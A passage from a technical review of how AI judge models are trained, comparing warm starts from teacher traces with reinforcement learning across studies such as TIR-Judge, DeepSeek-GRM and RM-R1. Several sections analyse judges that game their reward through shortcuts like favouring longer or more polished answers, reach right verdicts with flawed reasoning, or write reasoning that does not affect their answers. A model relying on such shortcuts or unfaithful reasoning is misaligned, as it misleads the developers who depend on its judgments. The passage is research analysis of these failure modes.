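| Gemini 2.5 Flash (teacher) | 78.0 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 90.1 | 80.9 | 74.6 |

Zero beats Distill on PPE correctness by 5.0 points at 4B and 2.7 at 8B, but trails it on IFBench by 3.4 points at 4B and 5.4 at 8B. Averaged over all six benchmarks, Zero leads by 1.3 points at 4B and trails by 0.2 at 8B. When the judges score one answer at a time, Zero does better on all six benchmarks at 4B but on only one at 8B.

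If small models need a teacher most, as RM-R1 argues, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, the 4B model was released after the 8B one, so they differ in more than size.

The averages also hide large differences between skills. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, Zero leads overall by 1.0 point at 4B and 1.8 at 8B. It leads by 8.3 and 11.4 points in mathematics, but Distill leads by 7.5 and 12.5 in instruction following. Distill is also 10 points better on safety at 4B, though the two judges are about level at 8B.

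The results on RewardBench's safety section fit the idea that a judge can't teach itself a skill it lacks. The untrained 4B model scores 80.9, Zero scores 78.2 and Distill scores 88.9. Only about 1,000 of the training examples concern safety, so RL had little safety data to learn from, but Gemini, which scores 96.5 on the section, could provide examples of good safety judgments.

### An uneven comparison

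Zero goes through a supervised stage in each cycle, so it isn't an RL-only judge. Its 8B version also inherits the distillation behind Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues report large gains from the first round of RL, before any fine-tuning, and further gains from the next two cycles. The experiment doesn't separate how much of those later gains came from the fine-tuning and how much from more RL.

Zero also had far more RL than Distill, with 23.0 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs compared with 8.5 hours. That is roughly the ratio expected from three rounds against one. Zero had two extra chances to pick a good checkpoint. A fairer test would put Distill through the same two cycles on its own outputs. It might then have kept its lead in instruction following and caught up in mathematics.

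The choice of teacher also favored Zero. With code, Gemini scores 78.0 on PPE correctness, 12 to 17 points above the untrained students, so they could learn from it at first. But Zero's 4B judge gets within 2 points of that score without training on any Gemini traces, which leaves little for imitation to add. On IFBench and CodeJudgeBench, both Distill judges score higher than Gemini. Within PPE, Gemini's one large advantage over Zero's 8B judge is on Python problems, where Gemini scores 85.2 and Zero's judge scores 68.8. The 8B Distill judge scores 63.2 on them, so training on Gemini's traces didn't transfer this skill.

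These problems weaken the result as evidence against distillation, but it still shows that a judge can learn to use code without a teacher's traces. Zero costs about $690 to train, and Distill costs about $340, including $130 for Gemini. The team recommends Distill when tests show that the teacher is clearly better than the student, and Zero when no better teacher exists or privacy rules out using one.

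### Filtered fine-tuning without RL

The team also fine-tuned the starting checkpoint on its own filtered traces without RL, which brought only modest gains. One likely reason is that the filter is weak. Another is that this method, unlike GRPO, learns nothing from wrong verdicts. EvalPlanner did learn from bad traces but still fell well short of J1 at 8B, so GRPO's fresh sampling may matter too.

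More data can make up for some of this. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained a family of judges called FARE only by repeatedly fine-tuning them on their own correct traces. They chose this method because a teacher's text differs from what the student would write, and because RL takes a lot of compute on large datasets. They assembled 2.5 million examples, almost 100 times as many as TIR-Judge used, and split them into batches. For each example in a batch, the current judge writes four traces and the team keeps one correct trace at random. The judge then trains on the kept traces before moving to the next batch.

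The larger judge started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 61.3 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 |

FARE-20B scores higher than J1's 70B judge on JudgeBench, PPE correctness and RM-Bench, though most of its ability came from the starting model. Training helped most on When2Call, which tests whether a judge can evaluate another model's use of tools. The team had built training data for this task by planting errors in correct function calls. The 8B judge also improved unevenly. It scores 80.3 on When2Call, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but 63.8 on PPE correctness, a point below Qwen3-8B.

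Filtered fine-tuning can therefore produce a strong judge, particularly on a narrow task with plentiful data. On PPE correctness, though, fine-tuning a 20B model on 2.5 million examples added less than 3 points, while TIR-Judge's recipe added 10 points to an 8B model using 26,000 examples, RL and code execution. The comparison is rough because the models started from different scores and only the 8B model could run code, but it suggests that most of Zero's gain comes from RL.

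### DeepSeek-GRM's two stages

DeepSeek-GRM uses the same kind of filter but belongs in a different category. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained this 27B judge from Google's Gemma 2. The judge writes principles for the question, critiques each answer against them, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

In the first stage, which the team calls rejective fine-tuning, a model judges each example three times. The team discards traces that fail to give the best answer the highest score. If all three traces are right, it drops the example as too easy to teach much. If all three are wrong, the team can name the best answer in the prompt and sample once more, much as RM-R1's team did with o3. With this hint, the model sometimes cuts its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

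The traces came from DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters, rather than from the Gemma model being trained. DeepSeek-GRM therefore uses distillation followed by RL, even though its name for the first stage suggests self-training. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-V2.5 scores 81.5, while the student scores 84.5 after the first stage and 86.0 after the second, so the teacher was not obviously a better judge than the student became.

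The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgments per group and a reward of +1 or −1. It uses a strong KL penalty, rather than a formatting reward, to keep the judge close to the fine-tuned checkpoint. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some categories, such as RewardBench's Chat section.

The team's ablations give average scores over RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE for all four combinations of the two stages.

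| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **No judging traces** | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| **Judging traces** | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Each stage adds about 2.7 points by itself and a little over 1 point when the other is also used. In RM-R1's ablation, distillation similarly added 3.2 points without RL and 0.6 with it. Two teams with different teachers, students and benchmarks found that a warm start and RL largely provide the same improvement. Here the warm start still adds 1.2 points with RL, measured on four benchmarks instead of one.

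All four judges in the table were first trained on general instructions because the team started from the raw pretrained Gemma, which had not learned to follow instructions. The first stage mixes about 1.07 million such examples with 186,000 judging traces. Without the general examples, the score after that stage falls from 68.8 to 63.3, twice the drop from removing the judging traces. Liu and colleagues also found that removing the traces written without a hint lowers the score by 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 for those written with a hint.

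The benefit of RL depends on how many judgments developers sample from the judge. With a single randomly sampled judgment per example, the judge averages 67.8 before RL and 67.9 after it. When the team adds up the scores from eight judgments, the average rises from 69.3 before RL to 70.6 after it. RL seems to have made the judge's separate attempts more useful in combination, so a developer who can run only one judgment per answer would miss that benefit.

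### Letting the student write and the teacher score

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the trace instead of the teacher. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes the appeal as combining the per-token feedback of ordinary distillation with RL's training on the student's own text.

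Let y be the student's trace, p the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. The training signal for the token at position t is:

$$a_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes "length" while listing its criteria, with a probability of 0.40 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher. The signal is log(0.05/0.40) = −2.08, so training makes that choice less likely. If the student had written "accuracy", with a probability of 0.10 under the student and 0.50 under the teacher, the signal would be +1.61. GRPO would give either word an advantage based only on the final verdict.

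The method requires the teacher's probability for every token, and in its usual form both models must use the same tokenizer. The teacher can therefore be an open model from the student's own family, but not a commercial model that returns only text.

The best evidence that on-policy distillation prepares a model for RL comes from mathematics and general reasoning. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. They prepared the student in different ways, applied the same kind of RL to each version, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

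| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

The three versions had almost the same accuracy before RL but were almost 12 points apart after it. The student prepared with ordinary distillation finished last, behind the one with no preparation. It had been slightly more accurate than the others before RL, so a developer who chose a checkpoint on that basis would have picked it.

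Dong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how varied the student's reasoning remains after preparation. They measured the student's uncertainty at words that steer the reasoning, using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. Average entropy was 0.97 for the unprepared student, 1.05 after on-policy distillation and 0.24 after fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. RL learns from differences among a model's attempts, so it has less to learn from when the student reasons the same way each time. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't isolate uncertainty from other effects of the preparation.

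In a second experiment with models that also read images, the advantage was much smaller. On-policy distillation finished at 63.0, compared with 61.7 for RL alone and 61.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. With these same models, training on the student's text gave better results than training on the teacher's, even though the teacher's full probabilities were available either way. The gain was 5.7 points when the measure of the gap between the two models penalized the student for neglecting tokens that the teacher favors, and 1.1 points when it penalized the student for favoring tokens that the teacher rejects.

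The team didn't match total compute across the pipelines, and it stopped each RL run when training became unstable, so some runs may have had longer to improve. The gain may also be smaller for judges, which need less preparation to produce some correct verdicts. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) uses a similar on-policy warm-up before RL for AI agents.

### On-policy distillation for judges

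Two teams applied the method to judges in 2026, but both used it instead of RL on the student. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to train one judge on several subjects at once without progress in one undoing progress in another. They used GRPO to train three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, all from the same 7B checkpoint. A fresh copy of that checkpoint then wrote its own judgments, and the specialist for each subject scored every token.

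The resulting judge beat one trained with GRPO on all three subjects at once. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the gains across these subjects were 1.5 points on RM-Bench, 2.3 on RewardBench, 7.4 on RewardBench 2 and 11.5 on JudgeBench. With DeepSeek's R1-distilled 7B model, they were between 2.1 and 6.1 points. In ablations with the R1-distilled model, the student averaged 79.5 over 12 sets of questions, slightly above the specialists' 79.1 on their own subjects.

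The specialists began as copies of the student, so the recipe needs no larger model. In that sense it is close to self-training, with RL supplying the knowledge and distillation combining it. But it takes three RL runs and a distillation run, while the baseline takes one RL run. Outside the three subjects, the distilled judge scored higher than the baseline on RM-Bench's chat questions (61.0 to 58.1) but lower on RMB's creative writing pairs (65.0 to 67.7).

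Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use one model as both student and teacher. People who label preference pairs often add a sentence or two explaining their choice, and ordinary RL doesn't use these explanations. In this method, the student is given only the question and the two answers, while the teacher is also given the annotator's explanation when it scores the student's tokens. For one pair, an annotator had called an explanation of a legal term "difficult to read". At the point where the judge names a criterion, the student spread its probability over several, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on readability.

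Self-distillation addresses the concern, raised in RM-R1, that weaker models trained with RL alone won't find good criteria. In a sample of 102 traces, the words that name and define criteria made up 17% of the tokens but carried 44% of the training signal. The self-distilled judges beat judges trained with a GRPO variant by 2 to 9 points on subjective question types, while RL remained competitive on questions with a right answer.

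The self-distilled judges also had more information, since their training used the annotators' explanations while the RL judges' used only the labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from the explanations rather than the method. Hong and colleagues found that judges can follow even good explanations too closely. Judges did better on unfamiliar data when training skipped the tokens where the explanation had most increased the teacher's certainty, perhaps because those tokens taught the student a particular word for a criterion instead of the idea behind it.

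## What a warm start adds

A warm start could teach a judge ways of evaluating an answer that the model would rarely or never try by itself. Or it could only make the judge's output more consistent, so that it follows the format, keeps its reasoning to a steady length and always reaches a verdict. A developer can teach consistent output easily, with a better prompt, a formatting reward or some of the judge's own traces. Missing skill is harder to add because it has to come from outside the model.

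### Lucky verdicts

In mathematics, a warm start may also have to give RL some right answers to work with, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all right or all wrong. If each output is right with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is unanimous is:

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Chance that one output is right | Unanimous groups of eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
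| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 66% |

When a model solves a mathematics problem only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. A warm start that raises the success rate to 10% makes more than half of the groups useful for training, because they contain at least one correct answer. A judge doesn't need a warm start for this purpose, since even guessing often gives the right verdict.

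The drawback is that lucky guesses earn credit. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on half its attempts at a pair and guesses on the rest. A typical group of eight then has four sound judgments, all of them right, and four guesses, two of them right. This is the same six-to-two split as in the earlier GRPO example, so the lucky guesses get +0.58 each, like the sound judgments, and the wrong ones get −1.73. The four guesses average −0.58, so although luck makes the signal noisier, RL still favors sound reasoning over many pairs.

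This assumes the judge reasons soundly fairly often. If only 5% of its attempts are sound, about two groups in three contain no sound judgment, and in those groups RL can only reward some guesses over others. A warm start that raised the share of sound attempts to 30% would cut the share of such groups to 6%. RM-R1 raises a concern of this kind, that weaker models rarely find good rubrics. If that is true, the arithmetic supports a warm start.

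It also assumes that bad reasoning is right only half the time, but a shortcut can do better than that. If the longer answer is the better one in 70% of training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer earns more reward than one that reasons carefully but is right 65% of the time. A warm start can make the shortcut rarer at first, but RL will still reward it.

Lucky verdicts also get through the filters that developers apply to warm-start traces, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a teacher is right on a share a of the pairs and makes mistakes only when it guesses. It must be guessing on 2(1 − a) of the pairs and getting lucky on half of those, so the lucky share of its right verdicts is:

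$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on about 75% of RM-R1's distillation pairs, which would make a third of its right verdicts lucky.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Measurements suggest that the formula is roughly right, although real judges don't simply reason or guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with the reasons human annotators gave for the same pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how well the two matched. On 49 examples the team labeled by hand, the best versions of this measure were right 92 to 94% of the time.

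| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Lucky share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, reasoning start | 65% | 44% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 22% |

Claude's critiques fail more often than guessing would predict. Claude may rely on shortcuts that work more than half the time, or it may have good reasons that the annotators didn't mention. On mathematics problems, the team found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, so developers who train models on mathematics often remove them or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do the same for a judge that compares two answers.

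*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lucky verdict. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second set of ads, mainly because the first broke the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but it praised the emojis and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking the length. OpenAI's larger o3 model identified both problems with the first set.

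The same paper provides evidence that RL on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the experts' reasons that also appeared in the judge's own list. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share to 25%, compared with 37% for a judge whose reward also depended on its reasons. That reward is a score for matching the experts' reasons if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong, so a right verdict with no matching reasons also gets no reward. Training with this reward also improved accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench.

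This measure is strict because a judge can make a good argument that no expert wrote down, and even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore grades whether the argument gives valid and well-supported reasons for the verdict. When judgments of a pair reach the same correct verdict, the method trains the judge to prefer the ones with better arguments.

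*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) gives its judge a bonus when the verdict is right and its main criticisms match the human ones. Few datasets include human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus on the rest of the data. For a 7B judge, this raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4, but training took 26% longer. The paper reports the second average as 64.8, which doesn't match its seven scores.

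RM-NLHF's comparison suggests that the reward could also explain the generic rubrics that the RM-R1 team blames on the lack of a teacher. The judge trained without the bonus used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques and more often called answers "comprehensive" and "clear". The judge trained with the bonus used 4,436 and more often called answers "incorrect" or "unrelated". Both started from the same checkpoint, so the difference came from the reward. RM-R1's RL-only judge likewise praised a list of sickle-cell symptoms as comprehensive without checking whether they were correct. A better reward might have fixed that as well as a teacher did, and it would have kept working throughout RL, whereas a warm start stops shaping the judge directly once RL begins.

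### A warm start with no reasoning in it

If a warm start helps by demonstrating good reasoning, one that contains no reasoning should do little. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. Its warm start teaches Qwen3 judges to output A or B as the first token. The loss raises the probability of the correct letter relative to the wrong one and penalizes any probability given to other tokens. The team then uses GRPO to train a slower mode, in which adding the word "tie" to the prompt signals the judge to reason before giving a verdict.

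They compared the result with a judge that went straight to RL. Both judges in each row below reason before their verdicts.

| Model | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RL-only | 89.8 | 85.0 | 55.1 |
| 4B | First-token training, then RL | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.4 |
| 8B | RL-only | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| 8B | First-token training, then RL | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

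At 4B, the warm start adds 14.3 points on JudgeBench and almost nothing elsewhere. Wu and colleagues report that the RL-only judge often failed to give a definite verdict on JudgeBench. If it was as accurate as the warm-started judge whenever it did answer, missing verdicts on about one pair in five would explain the whole gap. The RL-only judge doesn't seem to have lacked judging skill, since it scored half a point higher than the warm-started judge on RM-Bench.

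The RL reward already gave −1 for breaking the format and 0 for a wrong verdict, so a formatting reward may not be enough to replace a warm start. A judge can learn to finish properly on its training pairs and still fail to do so on harder ones, perhaps because it reasons for too long.

The 8B results are harder to interpret. The warm start helps on all three benchmarks, by up to 4.8 points, and the paper doesn't mention missing verdicts at this size. But the RL-only 8B judge did worse than the RL-only 4B judge on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. A larger model from the same family would normally do better, so the RL-only 8B run may have gone badly, but we can't tell from one run per recipe.

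The first-token stage trains on preference labels, so it teaches the model which answers people prefer as well as the format, and the warm-started judge had more training on labels overall. But any gain the 8B judge made did not come from copying reasoning. A developer who sees a similar gain after distillation shouldn't assume that the teacher's traces caused it.

### Stable length and correct format

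*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy from stability more clearly, though it trains a generative critic rather than a preference judge. The critic reads part of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicts whether the model writing it will succeed. Like a judge, it reasons in text before giving a score, here from 0 to 10. RL then rewards the critic for scores close to the actual outcome.

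For the warm start, GPT-5 wrote reasoning traces for partial solutions to 12,800 problems. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a raw pretrained model, on these traces without filtering them. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions after the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

| Critic | Error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after supervised training on GPT-5's traces | 0.137 |
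| RL-only | 0.056 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 0.051 |

RL alone achieved 98% of the full recipe's improvement. The critic trained with RL alone was typically off by about 0.24, and the warm-started critic by about 0.23. The two differed more in the length of their reasoning. Without supervised training, the critic's reasoning started out longer and its length fluctuated substantially throughout RL, while the length of the warm-started critic's reasoning stayed within a narrow range. Shan and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage is helpful but not necessary.

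This experiment was unlikely to show much skill transfer, because the teacher was poor at the task. GPT-5 had no information about the solver's ability, and the student nearly matched it after supervised training alone. The reward also differs from a judge's, since a prediction in the middle of the scale always earns partial credit. Still, the experiment is a useful example of a warm start that mainly adds predictability.

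Predictable length is useful to a developer who will use a judge on millions of answers, but some judges achieve it with RL alone. J1's traces settled at around 500 tokens without a warm start, while RM-R1's 14B judge became unstable near the end of RL-only training.

Some judges have almost no format left to learn. Xu and colleagues counted errors in the code that TIR-Judge's 8B models wrote while judging.

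| Error | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Distill | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.97% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Syntax | 4.95% | 3.65% | 1.20% |

The untrained model broke the format less than 1% of the time, so better formatting can't explain a 10-point gain on PPE correctness. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to better code and reasoning. The result is good evidence that training as a whole teaches more than format, but weaker evidence about warm starts, because the comparison is between trained judges and an untrained one. Both trained versions also had a supervised stage, and the one that learned from a teacher made three times as many syntax errors as the one that learned from its own traces. Xu and colleagues also say that fine-tuning on the judge's own traces made its use of code more "format-correct and efficient", which suggests that tidier output played some part.

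### Llama, Mistral and Qwen

A warm start may matter more for some model families than others. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three base models to solve mathematics problems, not to judge answers. The scores are average accuracy over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

| Base model | Supervised only | RL-only | Supervised, then RL |
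|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 39.3 | Not reported |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.3 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.1 | 8.8 | 11.0 |

RL-only training scores higher than supervised training on Qwen but lower on Llama and Mistral. The averages understate the difference because they include a multiple-choice science benchmark, on which even a weak model can score above 25%. On MATH-500, Llama scored 12.6% with RL alone and 29.8% with supervised training.

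One explanation is that Qwen had already learned to reason about mathematics before RL, and the other two had not. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler one, that the raw Llama and Mistral models struggle to follow formatting instructions. Llama's outputs averaged 2,763 tokens after RL-only training, over four times as long as after supervised training, so its trouble clearly went beyond mathematics. The team also reports RL learning rates for Llama and Mistral that were a fifth and a tenth of Qwen's. If the RL-only runs used the same rates, those models had less chance to improve.

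RL added only 1.6 points to the warm-started Llama and nothing to Mistral. If the warm start had only fixed the format, RL should then have improved both models, as it did Xiaohongshu's judge. The lack of progress fits a shortage of skill at least as well as a format problem, though low learning rates could also explain it.

Judges haven't shown the same dependence on Qwen. RL without judging traces improved J1's Llama models and DeepSeek-GRM's Gemma model. Unlike the raw Llama and Mistral models in the mathematics experiments, these had already been trained to follow instructions. Judging also gives even a weak model frequent rewards. The mathematics results are therefore a reason for caution with raw base models, but they are weak evidence that an instruction-tuned Llama needs distillation.

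### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

Even when RL improves accuracy, the model may not be using its reasoning to reach its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using puzzles such as carrying out a series of operations on a grid of numbers. They didn't test judges, but they trained with the same kind of reward, which depended only on the final answer.

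The team cut each trace short after every token and forced the model to answer early. If the model already gives its final answer with the same probability before it has reasoned, the trace can't be what led it there. The measure averages the difference over all T tokens in the trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and increases as the difference between them grows. A score near 0 means the reasoning had almost no effect.

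With RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score fell on 19 of 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18 of them. The team also tested whether another model could infer the answer from the trace without seeing the puzzle. On tasks where the trained model did badly on both measures, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the remaining tasks, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points better.

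The team then tried a warm start on eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no effect. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote traces that explained the steps as if to a student. The team trained the smaller model on the reasoning text but not the final answers, so the warm start couldn't teach the answers directly.

- Without a warm start, CIR ended at about 0.05 and accuracy levelled off at about 30%.
- With two or eight traces, CIR ended between 0.18 and 0.28.
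- With 64 or 512 traces, CIR reached about 0.4. The runs with more traces finished with accuracy of roughly 50 to 63%.

The rise in accuracy is the best evidence here that a warm start can teach a model something it doesn't learn through RL. Yu and colleagues also added CIR to the reward. This made the reasoning matter more, but accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RL and didn't reliably improve on tasks where the model began near zero. Their explanation is that such a reward changes how a model uses its reasoning without giving it new information about the task. They report the two remedies in separate experiments, so the comparison is loose.

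However, two or eight examples can't teach a model much from scratch. They probably prompted it to write out intermediate steps it could already carry out. That effect is somewhere between learning a format and learning a skill, and a detailed prompt might have had the same effect. The gains from larger sets seem closer to learning a skill.

Judges may also produce reasoning that has no effect. Outside mathematics and code, the Reward Reasoning Model scored lower on RewardBench than a version trained to give its verdict immediately. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on puzzles where the trace didn't matter. Their test would be easy to run on a judge by cutting its trace after the rubric and asking for a verdict. If the verdict rarely changed after that point, a teacher's careful comparison of the two answers would add little to accuracy.

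### Whether RL adds abilities

The dispute over warm starts is part of a wider disagreement about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL didn't raise the chance that at least one of several answers was correct, which supports the second view.

That test doesn't work for judges. A judge that guesses eight times gets at least one verdict right 99.6% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test can't measure ability. Researchers would instead need to count how often at least one of the eight traces is sound, before and after RL. Datasets with human critiques, such as HelpSteer3, make this possible.

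Yu and colleagues' results on puzzles offer some support for the selection view. The tasks on which the model's reasoning affected its answers before RL tended to be the same ones afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.62 for whether another model could recover the answer from the trace. RL thus tended to preserve the quality of reasoning the model started with. The exceptions were tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points, where both measures reliably improved. RL may have taught the model something new on those tasks, or it may have made a rare but successful approach common.

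TIR-Judge's use of code also looks like selection. The untrained Qwen3-8B already wrote valid Python about 95% of the time, but access to code didn't make it a better judge. It mostly had to learn through RL what to check and when. This kind of selection can add 10 points, so RL-only judges need not be weak even if RL is limited in the new abilities it can add.

TIR-Judge's distilled 4B judge improved on safety in RewardBench, but its Zero judge didn't. Selection may therefore not have been enough for safety, although more safety pairs might have closed the gap without a teacher.

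## What a judge inherits from its teacher

A warm start on a teacher's traces can pass on the teacher's mistakes and preferences along with its skills. RL can correct some of these later, because the judge gets less reward for a wrong verdict. It has much less effect on shortcuts that usually produce the right verdict, such as preferring long answers.

### RM-R1's argument about shortcuts

RM-R1's appendix gives a formal argument that distillation alone tends to leave such shortcuts in place. Chen and colleagues compare the true criterion for choosing an answer, which always matches the label, with a shortcut that usually does. A judge can learn to tell the two apart only from cases where they disagree. A teacher that relies on the shortcut gets those cases wrong, so a developer who discards wrong traces also loses many of the cases that would expose the shortcut.

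Suppose a share α of the traces passes the filter. Let ε be the share of passing traces in which the two rules disagree, and d the same share among the discarded traces. Across all traces, the share is:

$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)d$$

If disagreements are more common among the discarded traces, then δ is larger than ε. For example, if 75% of traces pass, and the rules disagree in 4% of those and 20% of the rest, then δ is 8%. Disagreements are then half as common in the student's training data as in the full set of traces.

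A small set of traces may contain no disagreements at all. The chance of this for N independent traces is:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

RM-R1's distillation set has about 8,700 traces. If the rules disagree in 1 of every 20,000 cases, the set has about a 65% chance of containing no disagreements. The RL stage uses 64,000 pairs with seven judgments each, or 448,000 samples. If the rules disagree in 1 of every 10,000 samples, the RL stage will include about 45 disagreements on average, and almost certainly at least one. Both rates are illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate either.

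The 448,000 samples aren't independent, because seven judgments of one pair all concern the same two answers. If disagreement depends on the pair, RL effectively has 64,000 chances to find a disagreement. It would still find at least one 99.8% of the time, but it would find only about six such pairs on average.

Finding six pairs also doesn't mean the judge will learn from them. At these rates, giving up the shortcut would improve the judge's RL accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Chen and colleagues are right that this incentive is larger than in distillation, where it would be 0.005 points, but both are tiny. GRPO may not even act on the incentive. If the judge follows the shortcut 99% of the time, all seven verdicts on such a pair will be wrong in 93% of groups, and unanimous groups provide no training signal.

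The argument also fits RM-R1's own pipeline poorly, because it depends on the developer discarding the teacher's failures. Chen and colleagues instead had o3 rewrite them, which kept the hard pairs in the set. The argument better fits recipes that keep only traces with correct verdicts, such as Think-RM's.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument supports adding RL after distillation, not leaving distillation out. It shows that a judge must follow the true criterion to earn the highest possible RL reward, with or without a warm start, so we can't use it to predict which kind of judge will get closer.

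RL also needs labels that penalize the shortcut. Besides the telltale token, the Skywork data that RM-R1 removed had a second pattern that gave away the label. Rejected answers were usually longer conversations, while preferred answers were usually single replies. RL would have rewarded a judge for learning either pattern. RM-R1 did keep about 8,500 chat pairs from a source it associates with length bias. If the longer answer is worse in many of those pairs, they would do more to correct a preference for length than a few cases found by chance.

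The argument is more convincing when the "shortcut" is copying the teacher. Claude was wrong on about 25% of RM-R1's distillation pairs, so a judge that copied Claude's verdicts could gain a lot of reward by departing from them. RL should be good at correcting errors this common, as long as the labels are right.

### Students that exaggerate a teacher's taste

Experiments on scalar reward models show how badly a student can fail to learn its teacher's judgment. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had several models answer the same prompts and asked a teacher to pick the better answer in each pair. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on those choices. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where style favors the right answer, and on its hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer.

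| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 83.8 | 48.2 |
| Student trained on GPT-4o's choices | 91.9 | 13.6 |
| RM-Distiller student, GPT-4o as teacher | 86.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, judging directly | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| Student trained on Qwen3-14B's choices | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| RM-Distiller student, Qwen3-14B as teacher | 87.2 | 34.6 |

GPT-4o is somewhat biased toward style, but the student trained on its choices picks the more attractive answer almost every time. The likely reason, which Chen and colleagues describe, is that when different models write the two answers, the better one often looks better too, so the teacher's choices rarely separate quality from style.

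RM-Distiller reduces the problem by having the teacher correct the worse answer with as few changes as possible. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list called L. The wrong answer recommends L[0], and the corrected version is the same sentence with L[-1], so style can't explain why one is better. The method also trains the student on the size of the teacher's preference and on the teacher's own answers, so the edits may not account for the whole improvement.

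These students learned only from the teacher's choices. A reasoning trace that explains each choice might prevent some of the damage, but the evidence is mixed. SynRM, an earlier method that attaches the teacher's written critique to each answer, raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 13.6 to 25.1 with GPT-4o as the teacher, but only from 19.8 to 20.0 with Qwen3-14B. Reasoning judges seem less vulnerable, since RM-R1's distilled 32B judge loses only 16 points between the easy and hard comparisons. However, that judge is also about ten times larger than these students and had RL after distillation, which could also explain the smaller loss.

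### Does imitation generalize?

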